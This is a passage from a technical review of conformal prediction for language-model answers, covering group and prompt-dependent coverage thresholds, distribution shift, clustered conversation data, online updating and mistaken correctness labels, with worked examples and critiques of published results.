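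The agreement on the first task is also weaker evidence than it looks. Without the adjustment for how often the language model chose from the set, the order reverses, with 27.4% for the single threshold and 9.9% for separate ones. Liu and colleagues cite this mismatch with the human results as a reason for including the adjustment, so the adjusted match is not an independent check. How often a decision-maker chooses from a set may also depend on the set, so the adjustment can remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The trials with people are better evidence that equal coverage can produce unequal benefits.

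### The case for equal coverage

In the three tasks with human trials, coverage under a single threshold differed between groups by at most 11 percentage points. In Ye and colleagues' tests on arithmetic problems with a 90% target, coverage in the worst group was 34 points below the overall figure. The fairness experiments did not test gaps this large, so they do not show that unequal coverage is harmless.

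Coverage matters most when people rarely choose an answer outside the set. In the human trial on occupations, more than 92% of choices in each group came from the set. A person who always chooses from the set cannot be right more often than the set contains the correct answer. A physician may also prefer five possible diagnoses to two if the shorter list is more likely to omit the right one. The longer list is less convenient but correctly reflects the model's uncertainty about the case.

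Liu and colleagues recommend equalizing the average size of the sets instead. Across the methods and tasks they tried, smaller differences in size tended to go with more equal benefits, and smaller differences in coverage with less equal ones. But equal size does not show whether the sets are correct, and a system can achieve it by making the sets equally unhelpful to everyone. In the occupation task, a method that limits the size of each set returned about 2.5 answers on average for both women and men, and never returned just one. It had the best fairness result, at 0.3%, but decision accuracy was only 80.9% for women and 78.0% for men, below the results with separate thresholds.

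The method that Liu and colleagues favour has a milder version of the same problem. It groups the possible answers by difficulty and gives each group its own threshold, whoever the question is about. On the occupation task it reduced the measure of unfairness to 1.6%. Accuracy was 81.0% for women and 78.5% for men, both lower than with separate thresholds for women and men. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which open-ended questions do not have.

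The developer can set a threshold for each group to meet a minimum coverage, then test separately, preferably with people, how much the sets improve decisions in that group. If the sets are too large to help a group, the developer needs a better model or score for it, because lowering the threshold would reduce the group's coverage.

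## Thresholds that vary with the prompt

Attributes such as difficulty and length vary continuously, so any division into groups separates some nearly identical prompts. A developer can instead make the threshold a function of the prompt's features, such as one that rises with difficulty. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to calibrate such a function and what it guarantees.

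### Conditional coverage as a family of weighted averages

If every prompt has coverage of exactly 1 − α, then average coverage is 1 − α under any weighting of the prompts. The converse also holds. Let Z be 1 if the set contains a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is 1 − α for every prompt if and only if

E[f(X)(Z − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f.

A non-negative f assigns a weight to each prompt. If f is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, the equation requires coverage of 1 − α among medical questions. If f is the length of the prompt, the equation requires coverage of 1 − α when prompts are weighted by length.

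No useful distribution-free method can satisfy the equation for every f, because that would guarantee coverage for each individual prompt. Gibbs and colleagues therefore require it only for a chosen class of functions, the linear combinations of d features:

f(x) = b₁φ₁(x) + … + b_dφ_d(x).

With a single constant feature, the requirement is overall coverage. If the features are instead group indicators, each equal to 1 inside its group and 0 outside, the requirement is coverage in every group. The groups may overlap.

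### Quantile regression with the new prompt included

The threshold function comes from minimizing the *pinball loss*. For a threshold θ and a correct answer's score S, the loss is

(1 − α)(S − θ) if S ≥ θ, and α(θ − S) if S < θ.

At α = 0.1, the loss for a threshold below the score is nine times the loss for one above it by the same amount. Raising θ slightly changes the total loss, per unit of increase, by adding α for each score below θ and subtracting 1 − α for each score above it. These changes balance when a fraction 1 − α of the scores lies below θ, so the best single threshold is the (1 − α)-quantile of the scores. Quantile regression replaces θ with a function g(x), here a linear combination of the features, and chooses the coefficients that minimize the total loss.

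The conformal version also includes the new prompt in the regression. Because that prompt's correct answer is unknown, the procedure adds the prompt to the calibration data with one candidate's score s, fits the regression, and keeps the candidate if s is no higher than the fitted threshold for that prompt. It repeats this for each candidate.

With only a constant feature, this is split conformal prediction. In the earlier example with nine questions and a 20% target, option B scored 0.69. Adding that score to the nine others makes every threshold from 0.69 to 0.72 a minimizer of the loss. The smallest is 0.69, so B stays. For option C, which scored 0.85, the minimizers run from 0.72 to 0.85. The smallest is 0.72, which is below C's score, so C drops out, as before. Gibbs and colleagues write that matching split conformal prediction requires the largest minimizer, but in this example the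 largest would keep C.

Fitting a regression for every candidate would be slow. Gibbs and colleagues prove that if one score is too high to keep, every higher score is too, so each prompt has a single cutoff. The system can find that cutoff by binary search, or more quickly by updating one fit.

The proof looks at small changes to the fitted function. Moving it slightly in the direction of f changes the loss by αf(X) for each covered example and by −(1 − α)f(X) for each missed one. At the minimum these changes cancel:

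Σ f(X_i)(Z_i − (1 − α)) = 0, summing over all n + 1 examples.

The new prompt enters the regression in the same way as the others, so under exchangeability every term has the same expected value, which must be zero. This argument does not account for scores exactly on the fitted threshold. These scores count as covered, so when f is non-negative, they can only raise the weighted coverage above 1 − α.

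### How far coverage can exceed the target

With d features and continuous scores, the fitted function typically passes exactly through about d of the scores. For groups, Gibbs and colleagues obtain

1 − α ≤ P(coverage given X in G) ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1)P(X in G)).

If 20 groups each contain 5% of prompts and there are 2,000 calibration prompts, coverage can exceed its target by at most 20/(2,001 × 0.05), or about 20 percentage points. For a 90% target, the upper bound on coverage is above 100%, so it is uninformative. With 20,000 calibration prompts, the excess is at most about 2 points.

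The bound covers the worst case, in which all 20 scores on the fitted threshold belong to the same group. With 2,000 prompts, a group has only about 100 examples, so those 20 would make up about a fifth of it. If the groups don't overlap, the method reduces to Mondrian calibration and each group has only one score on the threshold. The excess is then at most 1 percentage point with 2,000 prompts and 0.1 points with 20,000.

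The upper bound requires continuous scores, so it does not apply to scores with many ties, such as answer frequencies. A randomized version of the method, which includes borderline candidates only some of the time, gives coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group, even with ties. The guarantees for both versions, like the basic conformal guarantee, hold on average over calibration sets.

Leaving the new prompt out of the regression, as Jung and colleagues did in 2023, is simpler but can reduce coverage. In Gibbs and colleagues' simulations, coverage fell noticeably short when the number of features was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration examples. With three features and several thousand prompts, including the new prompt makes little difference.

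### Overlapping groups

For Arabic and medical questions, the threshold function could be

g(x) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if Arabic) + b₂ × (1 if medical).

The threshold for an Arabic medical question includes all three terms, so the developer does not have to choose between the threshold for Arabic questions and the one for medical questions. Ten yes-or-no attributes require 11 coefficients, whereas setting a separate threshold for every combination would require 1,024 thresholds. For each attribute, the guarantee holds for the prompts that have it and, because of the constant term, for the prompts that don't.

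The guarantee does not hold for combinations of attributes. Suppose 10% of questions are both Arabic and medical, 10% are only Arabic, 10% are only medical, and 70% are neither. Miscoverage could be 20% for Arabic medical questions, zero for questions with exactly one attribute, and 11.4% for the rest. It would then be 10% overall, and also 10% for Arabic questions and for medical questions. A developer who wants to protect Arabic medical questions has to add an indicator for them.

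### Conditional Factuality Control

Ye and colleagues apply this method to sampled answers under the name Conditional Factuality Control. A verifier gives each sample a score between 0 and 1, and each calibration prompt contributes the lowest score among its correct samples. For a new prompt x, let g_s(x) be the fitted threshold when the regression includes x with a trial score s. The system uses the largest s in the range from 0 to 1 that satisfies

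s ≤ g_s(x),

and returns every sample that scores no higher. This is a fixed-point rule, because the trial score affects the threshold it must not exceed.

For GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the features were a constant, the average verifier loss T over five samples, and T². For TriviaQA, the features encoded the split, mentioned earlier, between the hardest 7.5% of prompts and the rest, so the method amounts to Mondrian calibration with two groups.

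The table compares the method with simpler ones. Each cell gives overall coverage, worst-group coverage and the average number of answers returned.

| Method | Simulation, 90% target | TriviaQA, 80% target | GSM8K, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 90.2%, 57.4%, 16.7 | 80.0%, 65.1%, 1.43 | 95.1%, 79.9%, 4.73 |
| Top-ranked answers, calibrated number | 90.6%, 58.2%, 16.0 | 81.6%, 69.7%, 1.75 | 96.4%, 86.5%, 1.00 |
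| Quantile regression without the new prompt | 90.2%, 84.3%, 15.7 | 79.6%, 76.3%, 1.69 | 94.9%, 88.5%, 4.01 |
| Conditional Factuality Control, full sets | 90.3%, 88.7%, 15.5 | 79.6%, 76.3%, 1.69 | 95.0%, 88.9%, 4.08 |
| Conditional Factuality Control, truncated sets | not tested | 76.2%, 65.4%, 1.21 | 94.8%, 88.5%, 2.35 |

The full sets have much higher worst-group coverage than those from a single threshold. In the simulation, their worst-group coverage is 88.7%, about what chance alone would produce if every group met the target. On GSM8K it is 88.9%, below the 92% or more that chance would produce in that case, so the improvement there is less complete.

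Ye and colleagues credit the improvement in the simulation to the exact conformal correction, because quantile regression without it reached only 84.3% coverage in the worst group. But the correction should hardly change the fitted threshold, since it adds one example to 10,000 and the simulated prompts differ only in a single difficulty value. Some other difference between the two implementations is a more likely explanation. On the real data, the correction made almost no difference.

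### Are the sets smaller?

In Ye and colleagues' main results, the threshold method with the smallest sets is a variant that truncates them. It finds the best-scoring answer in the full set and discards every accepted answer that the model sampled after it. The coverage theorem applies to the full set, not the truncated one. On TriviaQA, truncation lowered overall coverage to 76.2% against a target of 80% and removed almost all of the improvement in the hard group. The full sets' coverage was within half a point of the target, but the sets were larger than those from a single threshold.

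On GSM8K, the top-ranked answer alone gave higher overall coverage than any of the threshold methods at a 95% target, which returned two to five answers. At a 90% target, the full sets contained 2.23 answers on average and covered 90.3% of prompts overall and 86.4% in the worst group. The top-ranked answer alone did as well in the worst group and covered six points more overall. The prompt-dependent threshold partly corrects for verifier scores that are not comparable between problems, but using only the ranking works better on this data set.

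Ye and colleagues also prove that a prompt-dependent threshold can give smaller sets than a single threshold with the same overall coverage. The proof assumes, among other things, that each extra point of coverage requires accepting a smaller share of the samples for hard prompts than for easy ones. The reverse seems more likely in practice, because hard prompts have fewer correct answers and less reliable scores. Moving coverage from easy prompts to hard ones should therefore usually make the average set larger.

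The simulation results agree with this. At the 90% target, the method's sets were smaller than those from a single threshold (15.5 answers compared with 16.7), but they were larger at all seven looser targets. For example, they contained 10.4 answers compared with 9.3 at 80%, and 4.8 compared with 3.3 at 55%. More even coverage may well be worth one extra answer.

### The high-confidence version

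Ye and colleagues also propose a version with the stricter guarantee, which has a second tolerance, δ. This version calibrates to a target that is lower than α by an amount proportional to √(log(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of calibration prompts.

This theorem bounds only the average over all prompts, although it is presented as a conditional guarantee. It gives no high-confidence guarantee for hard prompts or any other group. It also assumes that the distribution of the best correct score is smooth for every prompt, with a known limit on its steepness. Exchangeability alone does not imply this, so the guarantee is not distribution-free in the usual sense.

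The proof also has a gap. This version adds a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, to keep the fit stable, but the proof relies on the coverage theorem for regression without a penalty. Gibbs and colleagues show that a penalty can reduce coverage. If it applies to the constant coefficient, the loss of overall coverage can be as large as the penalty strength times that coefficient's average value. With a strength of 0.05 and an average of 0.6, the loss could reach 3 percentage points. Exempting the constant would avoid this loss, but the stability argument depends on penalizing every coefficient.

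In the simulations, Ye and colleagues set δ to 0.90, which corresponds to a confidence of only 10%. For 95% confidence, their formula would make the adjustment to the target 5.3 times as large.

### What the guarantee means when no sample is correct

If no sampled answer is correct, there is no lowest score among correct answers, so Ye and colleagues set it to 1, the worst possible value, in their simulation. The threshold can also reach 1, and the prompt then counts as covered under the theorem even though its set contains no correct answer.

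In the earlier example with 20 samples per prompt, 35.8% of hard prompts have no correct sample. Suppose the features distinguish easy prompts from hard ones and the target miscoverage is 10%. More than 10% of the hard calibration prompts have a score of 1, so the threshold for hard prompts is also 1 and the system returns all 20 samples. The theorem's condition holds for every hard prompt, yet 35.8% of their sets contain no correct answer. A prompt-dependent threshold cannot lower a group's risk floor, and here the floor exceeds the target without violating the formal guarantee. The simulation's coverage figures do not have this problem because Ye and colleagues measured them with the true labels.

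Prompts without a correct sample also violate the smoothness assumption of the high-confidence theorem, because they give a score of exactly 1 positive probability.

The "everything else" element from Noorani and colleagues' method can fix this problem. The developer gives it a fixed score above 1, counts it as correct when no sample is, and lets the threshold exceed 1. Gibbs and colleagues' theorem then applies without relying on a false equivalence. Since the threshold depends on the features, the system can include the element mainly for prompts that are likely to have no correct sample.

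### Target levels that vary with the prompt

When a hard prompt would need a very large set, the developer can lower the coverage target for that prompt and tell the user. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, did this when filtering claims out of answers. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. To guarantee with 90% probability that no false claim remained, they had to remove nearly the whole answer, but they could keep almost all of it at 63%.

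Their method first uses separate data to learn a function α(x) that gives each prompt its own error rate, chosen here to keep at least 70% of the claims. It then fits the quantile regression with α(X_i) in the pinball loss for each example. If Z is 1 when the filtered text meets the standard for correctness, the randomized version satisfies

E[f(X)(Z − (1 − α(X)))] = 0

for every f in the chosen class.

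The choice of class determines whether the stated levels are accurate. With only a constant feature, the average stated level matches the average success rate, but individual levels can be wrong. A system could state 90% for half of its answers and 60% for the other half while both halves were correct 75% of the time. Cherian and colleagues ran a simulation in which actual coverage was unrelated to the stated level. To correct this, they add features that depend on the stated level, such as an indicator for levels between 70% and 75%.

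The method was tested on medical questions, with 2,354 examples for calibration and 500 for testing. The stated levels ranged from 50% to 85% and were close to the observed success rates. Those success rates depend on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer. At a fixed level of 90%, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims, or 39% with an improved score.

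The same regression would work for candidate sets if it predicted the lowest score among the correct samples. A developer could choose levels that keep most sets to five answers or fewer. A hard question might then come with five answers and a stated coverage of 70%.

### Rescaling the scores

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) uses quantile regression only to rescale the scores. A small neural network predicts the relevant quantile τ(x) from a numerical representation of the prompt. The system divides each score by τ(x), then uses separate data to calibrate one threshold for the rescaled scores. The method also works for multiple-choice questions.

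The guarantee covers only the overall error rate, and it holds no matter how poorly the network predicts. Whether coverage is similar across topics depends on how well the network predicts.

In the main tests, older models wrote about eight categories of subject, such as cities and inventions. The target was for 80% of filtered texts to contain no false claims. The table compares four methods. The first figure in each cell is the average distance between the target and the categories' success rates, after each rate is averaged over the random splits. The second is the typical distance in a single split, calculated as a root mean square from the published means and standard deviations. Both are in percentage points.

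| Method | Needs the prompt's category | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | No | 3.6, 5.5 | 6.5, 8.4 |
| Rescaled scores | No | 0.9, 5.8 | 0.9, 5.9 |
| Cherian and colleagues' method | Yes | 1.6, 5.8 | 2.1, 5.8 |
| Separate threshold per category | Yes | 0.3, 5.0 | 0.5, 4.9 |

Rubashevskii and colleagues emphasize the first measure, on which rescaling is far better than a single threshold. But a developer calibrates only once, so the second measure is more relevant. On that measure, rescaling was much better for Gemma but slightly worse for Mistral, because the extra variation between splits outweighed the gain in average accuracy. Some of this variation is measurement error, since each category had only about 90 test texts. Separate thresholds for each category were the most accurate for both models, so there is little reason to avoid them when the categories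 are known and each has enough labels.

### Limiting the spread of miscoverage

Another approach limits how unevenly miscoverage is spread. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat conditional miscoverage as a function and control its size over a chosen family of weightings, such as neighbourhoods of similar inputs. They focus on the root mean square, which gives extra weight to high values. In the earlier example, where miscoverage is 6% on easy prompts and 46% on hard ones, the average is 10% but the root mean square is 15.6%.

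Limiting average miscoverage to 10% allows up to a quarter of the neighbourhoods to have miscoverage of 40%, while limiting the root mean square to 10% allows at most 6.25% of them to be that high. Some neighbourhoods can still exceed the target, and nobody specifies in advance which ones. Lee and Ren tested the method on simulated data and measurements of abalone, not on text. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) uses separate thresholds for different types of image to make the error rate more even in medical image segmentation.

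### Choosing the features

As with the grouping rule in Mondrian calibration, the developer must choose the features without using the calibration prompts and be able to compute them without the correct answer. Each feature adds requirements for the threshold to meet, so irrelevant ones make the results worse. Gibbs and colleagues simulated features unrelated to the outcome and found that adding more of them made the prediction intervals longer and conditional coverage less accurate. A regression with as many features as examples can pass through every score, including any trial score for the new prompt, so the system has to return every candidate.

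With too few features, or the wrong ones, the guarantee does not cover some groups of prompts. Suppose the developer uses a constant and a difficulty rating from 1 to 5, with equal numbers of prompts at each rating. Miscoverage of 20%, 5%, 0%, 5% and 20% at the five ratings would satisfy the guarantee for a 10% target, because the plain average and the average weighted by difficulty are both 10%. Adding the square of the rating rules out this pattern but allows others, such as 5%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 15%. With the features used for GSM8K, the guarantee therefore does not cover the hardest fifth of the problems, the kind of group on which Ye and colleagues judged the method.

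Ye and colleagues compared three sets of features on TriviaQA, using a 70% coverage target and the high-confidence version's full sets. Coverage in the hard group was 49.3% with a single threshold. It rose to 53.2% with a feature for how widely the sampled answers varied, 57.4% with one for the highest verifier loss, and 69.2% with features that identified the hard group itself. The last result was the best partly because the features matched the groups used for the evaluation. A developer who cares about a particular group should therefore give it its own indicator instead of relying on a related continuous feature.

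Sometimes the group is unknown when a prompt arrives. Gibbs and colleagues had this problem with microscope images from 14 experiments, because a new image has no experiment label. They trained a classifier to predict the experiment and used its probabilities as features, which brought coverage close to the target in every experiment. A developer could do the same with a classifier for the topic of a prompt. The formal guarantee would then apply to average coverage weighted by the classifier's probabilities. Coverage on medical questions, for example, could still be low if the classifier often failed to recognize them.

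The fitted regression can also help find groups that need protection. In a study of crime rates in US communities, Gibbs and colleagues guaranteed coverage under weightings by racial composition and used a penalized regression for the other attributes. They estimated from the fit that coverage would be too low in communities with older populations and too high in those with high incomes. At the two points they checked, the estimates closely matched measured coverage. A developer who finds such a gap can add a feature for it and recalibrate, preferably on new data.

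## Shifted inputs and mistaken correctness labels

The guarantees described so far assume that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts and that the correctness check is accurate. Take again the system that misses on 6% of easy prompts and 46% of hard ones. Its overall miscoverage is 10% as long as 90% of the prompts are easy. If users begin to send easy and hard prompts in equal numbers, the weighted average becomes

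0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 46% = 26%.

The model, the threshold and the miscoverage within each group are unchanged. The miscoverage estimated from the old calibration set is still 10%, so the developer cannot detect the rise without labels for recent prompts.

### New topics and changed settings

A new topic can have a much larger effect. In the *SConU* experiments, Wang and colleagues calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on psychology questions and tested it on 13 other subjects, with a miscoverage target of 28%. Miscoverage usually exceeded the target and reached 83% in mathematics. Many sets were empty because no answer to a harder question met the score threshold.

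Scores can also shift when the prompts stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models under 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision of the stored weights, changing nothing else. Operators often reduce this precision to save memory. The table shows average coverage for a 90% target at one combination (4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5).

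| Data | Calibrated at the same settings | Calibrated at other settings, average | Calibrated at other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

For example, halving the temperature squares the option probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so 50%, 30%, 12% and 8% become about 69%, 25%, 4% and 2%. With a cutoff of 28%, the system returns two options before the change and one after it. However, Doula and Mühlhäuser found that the same mismatch could lower coverage for one model and raise it for another, so a fixed safety margin is not a reliable remedy.

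The simplest remedy is to run the labelled prompts again at the new settings and recalibrate, which needs no new reference answers. If a provider might change the settings without notice, the developer can calibrate separately at each likely combination and use the highest threshold. The resulting sets are valid for every combination tried, but they are larger. A new model version or system prompt can shift the scores in the same way and also requires recalibration.

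### Several questions from one conversation

Questions from one conversation tend to share a topic and a level of difficulty, so a thousand of them can contain much less information than a thousand independent questions. In an extreme case, 100 conversations supply ten questions each, and the ten questions within each conversation have practically the same score. At a 10% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, which belongs to the conversation with the 91st smallest score. Coverage for a new conversation still averages 90.1%, but it varies between calibration sets as if the developer had only 100 labels, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points instead of the 0.9 expected from a thousand independent questions.

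With very few conversations, even average coverage falls below the target. If five conversations supply 200 questions each, the 901st of the 1,000 scores belongs to the worst conversation. A new conversation has a one in six chance of being worse than all five, so coverage is about 83%.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, studied this problem for repeated observations of the same patients. One of their solutions draws one observation at random from each patient. If one question is drawn from each conversation in the same way, those questions are exchangeable with one drawn from a new conversation. A single draw discards most of the labels, so when a guarantee is necessary, they recommend repeating the draw and combining the results. Pooling all the observations has only an asymptotic guarantee. Lee, Barber and Willett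 (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, extend conformal prediction to such data through a hierarchical form of exchangeability. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers a new observation from a group that is already partly observed, such as the next question in a conversation whose earlier answers someone has checked.

A user may also need every set in a conversation to contain a correct answer. If each of ten sets has a 10% chance of missing, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 100%. Limiting each set's chance to 1% would keep the chance of any miss within 10%, provided each bound holds for the prompts that occur at that turn. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly divides the allowed error among the turns of a reasoning process that can stop early. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a method for translating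 instructions into logical formulas, instead treats each whole sequence of prompts as one calibration example. Separate sequences can be independent even though each prompt within a sequence depends on the one before.

### Weighting the calibration prompts

If the developer knows how the mix of prompts has changed, calibration can give more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define the weight w(x) as the probability of prompt x in use divided by its probability in the calibration data. For a new prompt x, calibration prompt i has the share

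p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)).

The threshold is the lowest score t for which the calibration prompts scoring t or less have a total share of at least 1 − α. The new prompt's share counts as a miss, as in the miss-counting rule. If that share exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the system returns every candidate. With equal weights, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

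The proof adapts the rank argument. Given all n + 1 prompts in no particular order, each one's chance of being the new prompt is now proportional to its weight. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α if the relation between prompts and correct answers does not change and every kind of prompt in use had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. The second condition is needed because weighting cannot correct for a topic that could never have appeared there.

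In the example, easy prompts have a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and hard ones 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each hard calibration prompt counts as much as nine easy ones, which raises the threshold. Miscoverage might then be 2% on easy prompts and 18% on hard ones, which averages 10% in the new mix but still exceeds the target on hard prompts. Separate or prompt-dependent thresholds give stronger protection, but weighting needs only one threshold.

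Unequal weights also reduce the precision of calibration. A common rule of thumb gives the effective number of examples as

(Σ w(X_i))² / Σ w(X_i)².

With these weights, 900 easy and 100 hard prompts have an effective sample size of 360, so calibration is about as precise as with 360 unweighted prompts. Tibshirani and colleagues saw this loss of precision in measurements of noise from aircraft wings. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with an artificial one. Weighting with the known ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, but it varied more between trials.

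*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) bounds how far miscoverage can exceed the target for a single calibration set. The bound grows with the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration examples. It is very loose. With a largest weight of 5, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, it allows an excess of at least 47 percentage points.

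### Estimating the weights

In practice, the weights are unknown, but a developer with unlabelled prompts from current use can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish those prompts from the calibration prompts. If the training data contains equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% probability of being from current use, the prompt's estimated weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

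Errors in the weights can reduce coverage. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) quotes an earlier result that the loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the weights. The result requires that the true and estimated weights each be scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution, and that the estimates not depend on the calibration examples. If a developer ignores the shift in the example and gives every prompt a weight of 1, the bound is 40 percentage points, but coverage falls by only 16.

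Bhattacharyya and Barber prove a much better bound for shifts that change only the shares of known groups. If group k makes up a share q_k of prompts in use and has n_k calibration prompts, each of these gets a weight of q_k/n_k. The threshold is the (1 − α)-quantile of the weighted scores, and

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (the largest q_k/n_k).

If half the prompts in use are hard, the loss is at most 0.5 percentage points with 100 hard calibration prompts, but could be 5 points with only ten. The system requires the overall mix but not the group of each new prompt. If the developer estimates the mix from m unlabelled prompts, the additional loss is at most 1/(m + 1). The bound does not apply if the prompts within a group change, for example if the hard prompts used to be about algebra and are now about law.

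### Weighting prompts by meaning

Often the developer has no suitable groups. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) train the classifier on vectors of 384 numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. A prompt very different from the calibration data could have such a large weight that the system would return every option. The researchers therefore replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt. This also lets them use one threshold for the whole batch of new prompts.

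Their main theorem is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ E[π_i d_i], summing over the calibration prompts.

Here π_i is the share of the total weight on calibration prompt i, and d_i measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when that prompt's score is swapped with the new prompt's score. If the distribution of scores varies gradually with the vectors, the loss is also small when the heavily weighted calibration prompts are close to the new prompt.

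A developer cannot calculate this loss without labels for the new prompts, so the theorem does not certify a particular level of coverage. It also holds for any weights computed from the prompts alone, including equal weights, so it does not prove that the estimated weights help.

The evidence that weighting helps is experimental. Lin and colleagues tested 16 older open models on six-option questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. The target coverage was 90%. With standard calibration, coverage fell well below that on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model and made severe shortfalls less common, while the sets grew modestly.

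Coverage improved most on the pairs where it had been lowest, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the method does more than enlarge all the sets. But a stricter target without weighting could produce the same pattern, since coverage of 70% can rise further than coverage of 95%. A comparison with unweighted sets of the same average size would be more informative.

### Declining unusual prompts

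A system can also refuse prompts that look unlike the calibration data. Wang and colleagues compute a conformal p-value for the prompt itself, using the model's uncertainty in place of a candidate answer's score. If the p-value is very small, meaning the model was rarely this uncertain during calibration, the system declines to answer. On the mathematics questions mentioned above, this reduced miscoverage from 83% to 15% among the questions the system still answered. A stricter version of the p-value counts only calibration prompts whose own sets would contain the correct answer. With this version, and with psychology or biology as the calibration subject, the system returned exactly one answer to every remaining question, and in most subjects none of these answers was wrong, which suggests that mainly easy questions remained.

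The test detects only unusual uncertainty, so it can miss prompts on a new topic if the model is confidently wrong about them. It also rejects some ordinary prompts. The conformal bound does not automatically apply to the prompts that remain, because the test filters the new prompts but not the calibration set.

Another filter predicts from the question alone whether the model will produce the reference answer at all. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* trains a classifier for this and reports average coverage of 74% on the questions the classifier accepts, compared with 65% on all questions.

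### Updating the threshold over time

If the correct answers become known soon after each prompt, the system can adjust as it runs. Gibbs and Candès introduced such a method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) notes that it guarantees long-run coverage under arbitrary shifts. The system keeps a working target α_t and updates it after each prompt:

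α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working target by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes therefore balance one miss.

Adding up the updates over T prompts gives

α_(T+1) − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses).

The working target cannot go far below 0 or above 1. The system returns every candidate when the target is below 0, so it cannot miss, and returns none when the target is above 1, so it always misses. The long-run miss rate therefore differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), which is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 prompts and 1 point after 10,000.

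This average over time can meet the target even when the miss rate is high in a particular week or for a particular group. The argument also fails for sampled answers, because even the full set of samples may not contain a correct answer. With a risk floor of 17.9% and a target of 10%, the working target would keep falling and the miss rate would never reach 10%.

### When the correctness check is wrong

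Even without any shift, the conformal bound applies to the answers that the check accepts. Let η be the probability that the check passes a set containing no truly correct answer. A set without a truly correct answer either fails the check, which happens with probability at most α, or passes it by mistake. Therefore

true miscoverage ≤ α + η.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets fail the check, and experts find that another 40 passed without containing a correct answer. True miscoverage is then at most 14%. If the experts also find a correct answer in 15 of the 100 sets that failed, true miscoverage is 12.5%. Wrongly accepting an answer can push true miscoverage above the bound, while wrongly rejecting a correct one only makes the sets larger than necessary.

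The check is more likely to make this mistake on large sets. If it accepts 2% of wrong answers, independently of one another, it passes a set of five wrong answers 9.6% of the time and a set of 20 wrong answers 33% of the time. In the example with 20 samples per prompt, the same error rate would make a true risk floor of 17.9% appear to be about 12%.

### Similarity, judges and ambiguity

The rate of false passes from a similarity cutoff depends on where the developer sets it. A low cutoff accepts wrong answers that share most of their words with the reference but differ in a key word, while a high cutoff rejects correct answers in unfamiliar wording.

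A judge model can recognize a paraphrase, but its errors may be concentrated in certain texts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) looked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It found none in most documents, but the judges were severely inconsistent on a minority. The same study calibrates a judge's ratings from 1 to 5 against human ratings and returns a range of plausible human ratings. A developer could apply a stricter check by accepting an answer only if the whole range is at or above the pass mark. If the range extends one point either way and the pass mark is 4, a rating of 5 passes, but a rating of 4 fails because its range includes 3.

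Ambiguous questions can make the reference incomplete. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction* gives the example "What is the capital of South Africa?", which has three valid answers because the branches of government sit in different cities. If the reference lists only Pretoria, the check marks Cape Town, the seat of parliament, as wrong. If the check accepts all three cities, a set can pass without including the one the user meant. The developer has to decide which meaning of "correct" the bound should cover.

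### Correcting for mistaken labels

The most direct correction is to have experts review a random sample of the sets returned for new prompts. If they find no false passes in 300 sets, η is at most 1.0% with 95% confidence. An automatic check can then label a large calibration set, and the experts need only measure how much its mistakes add to miscoverage.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses a small number of human labels to turn the verdicts of several noisy judges into calibrated probabilities. An optional conformal step then returns a set containing "correct", "incorrect" or both, and this set includes the true verdict at a chosen rate. The developer could treat "both" as a failed check.

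Other methods correct the threshold mathematically. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a model in which a calibration label is replaced, with known probability β, by one of k options chosen at random. At any threshold,

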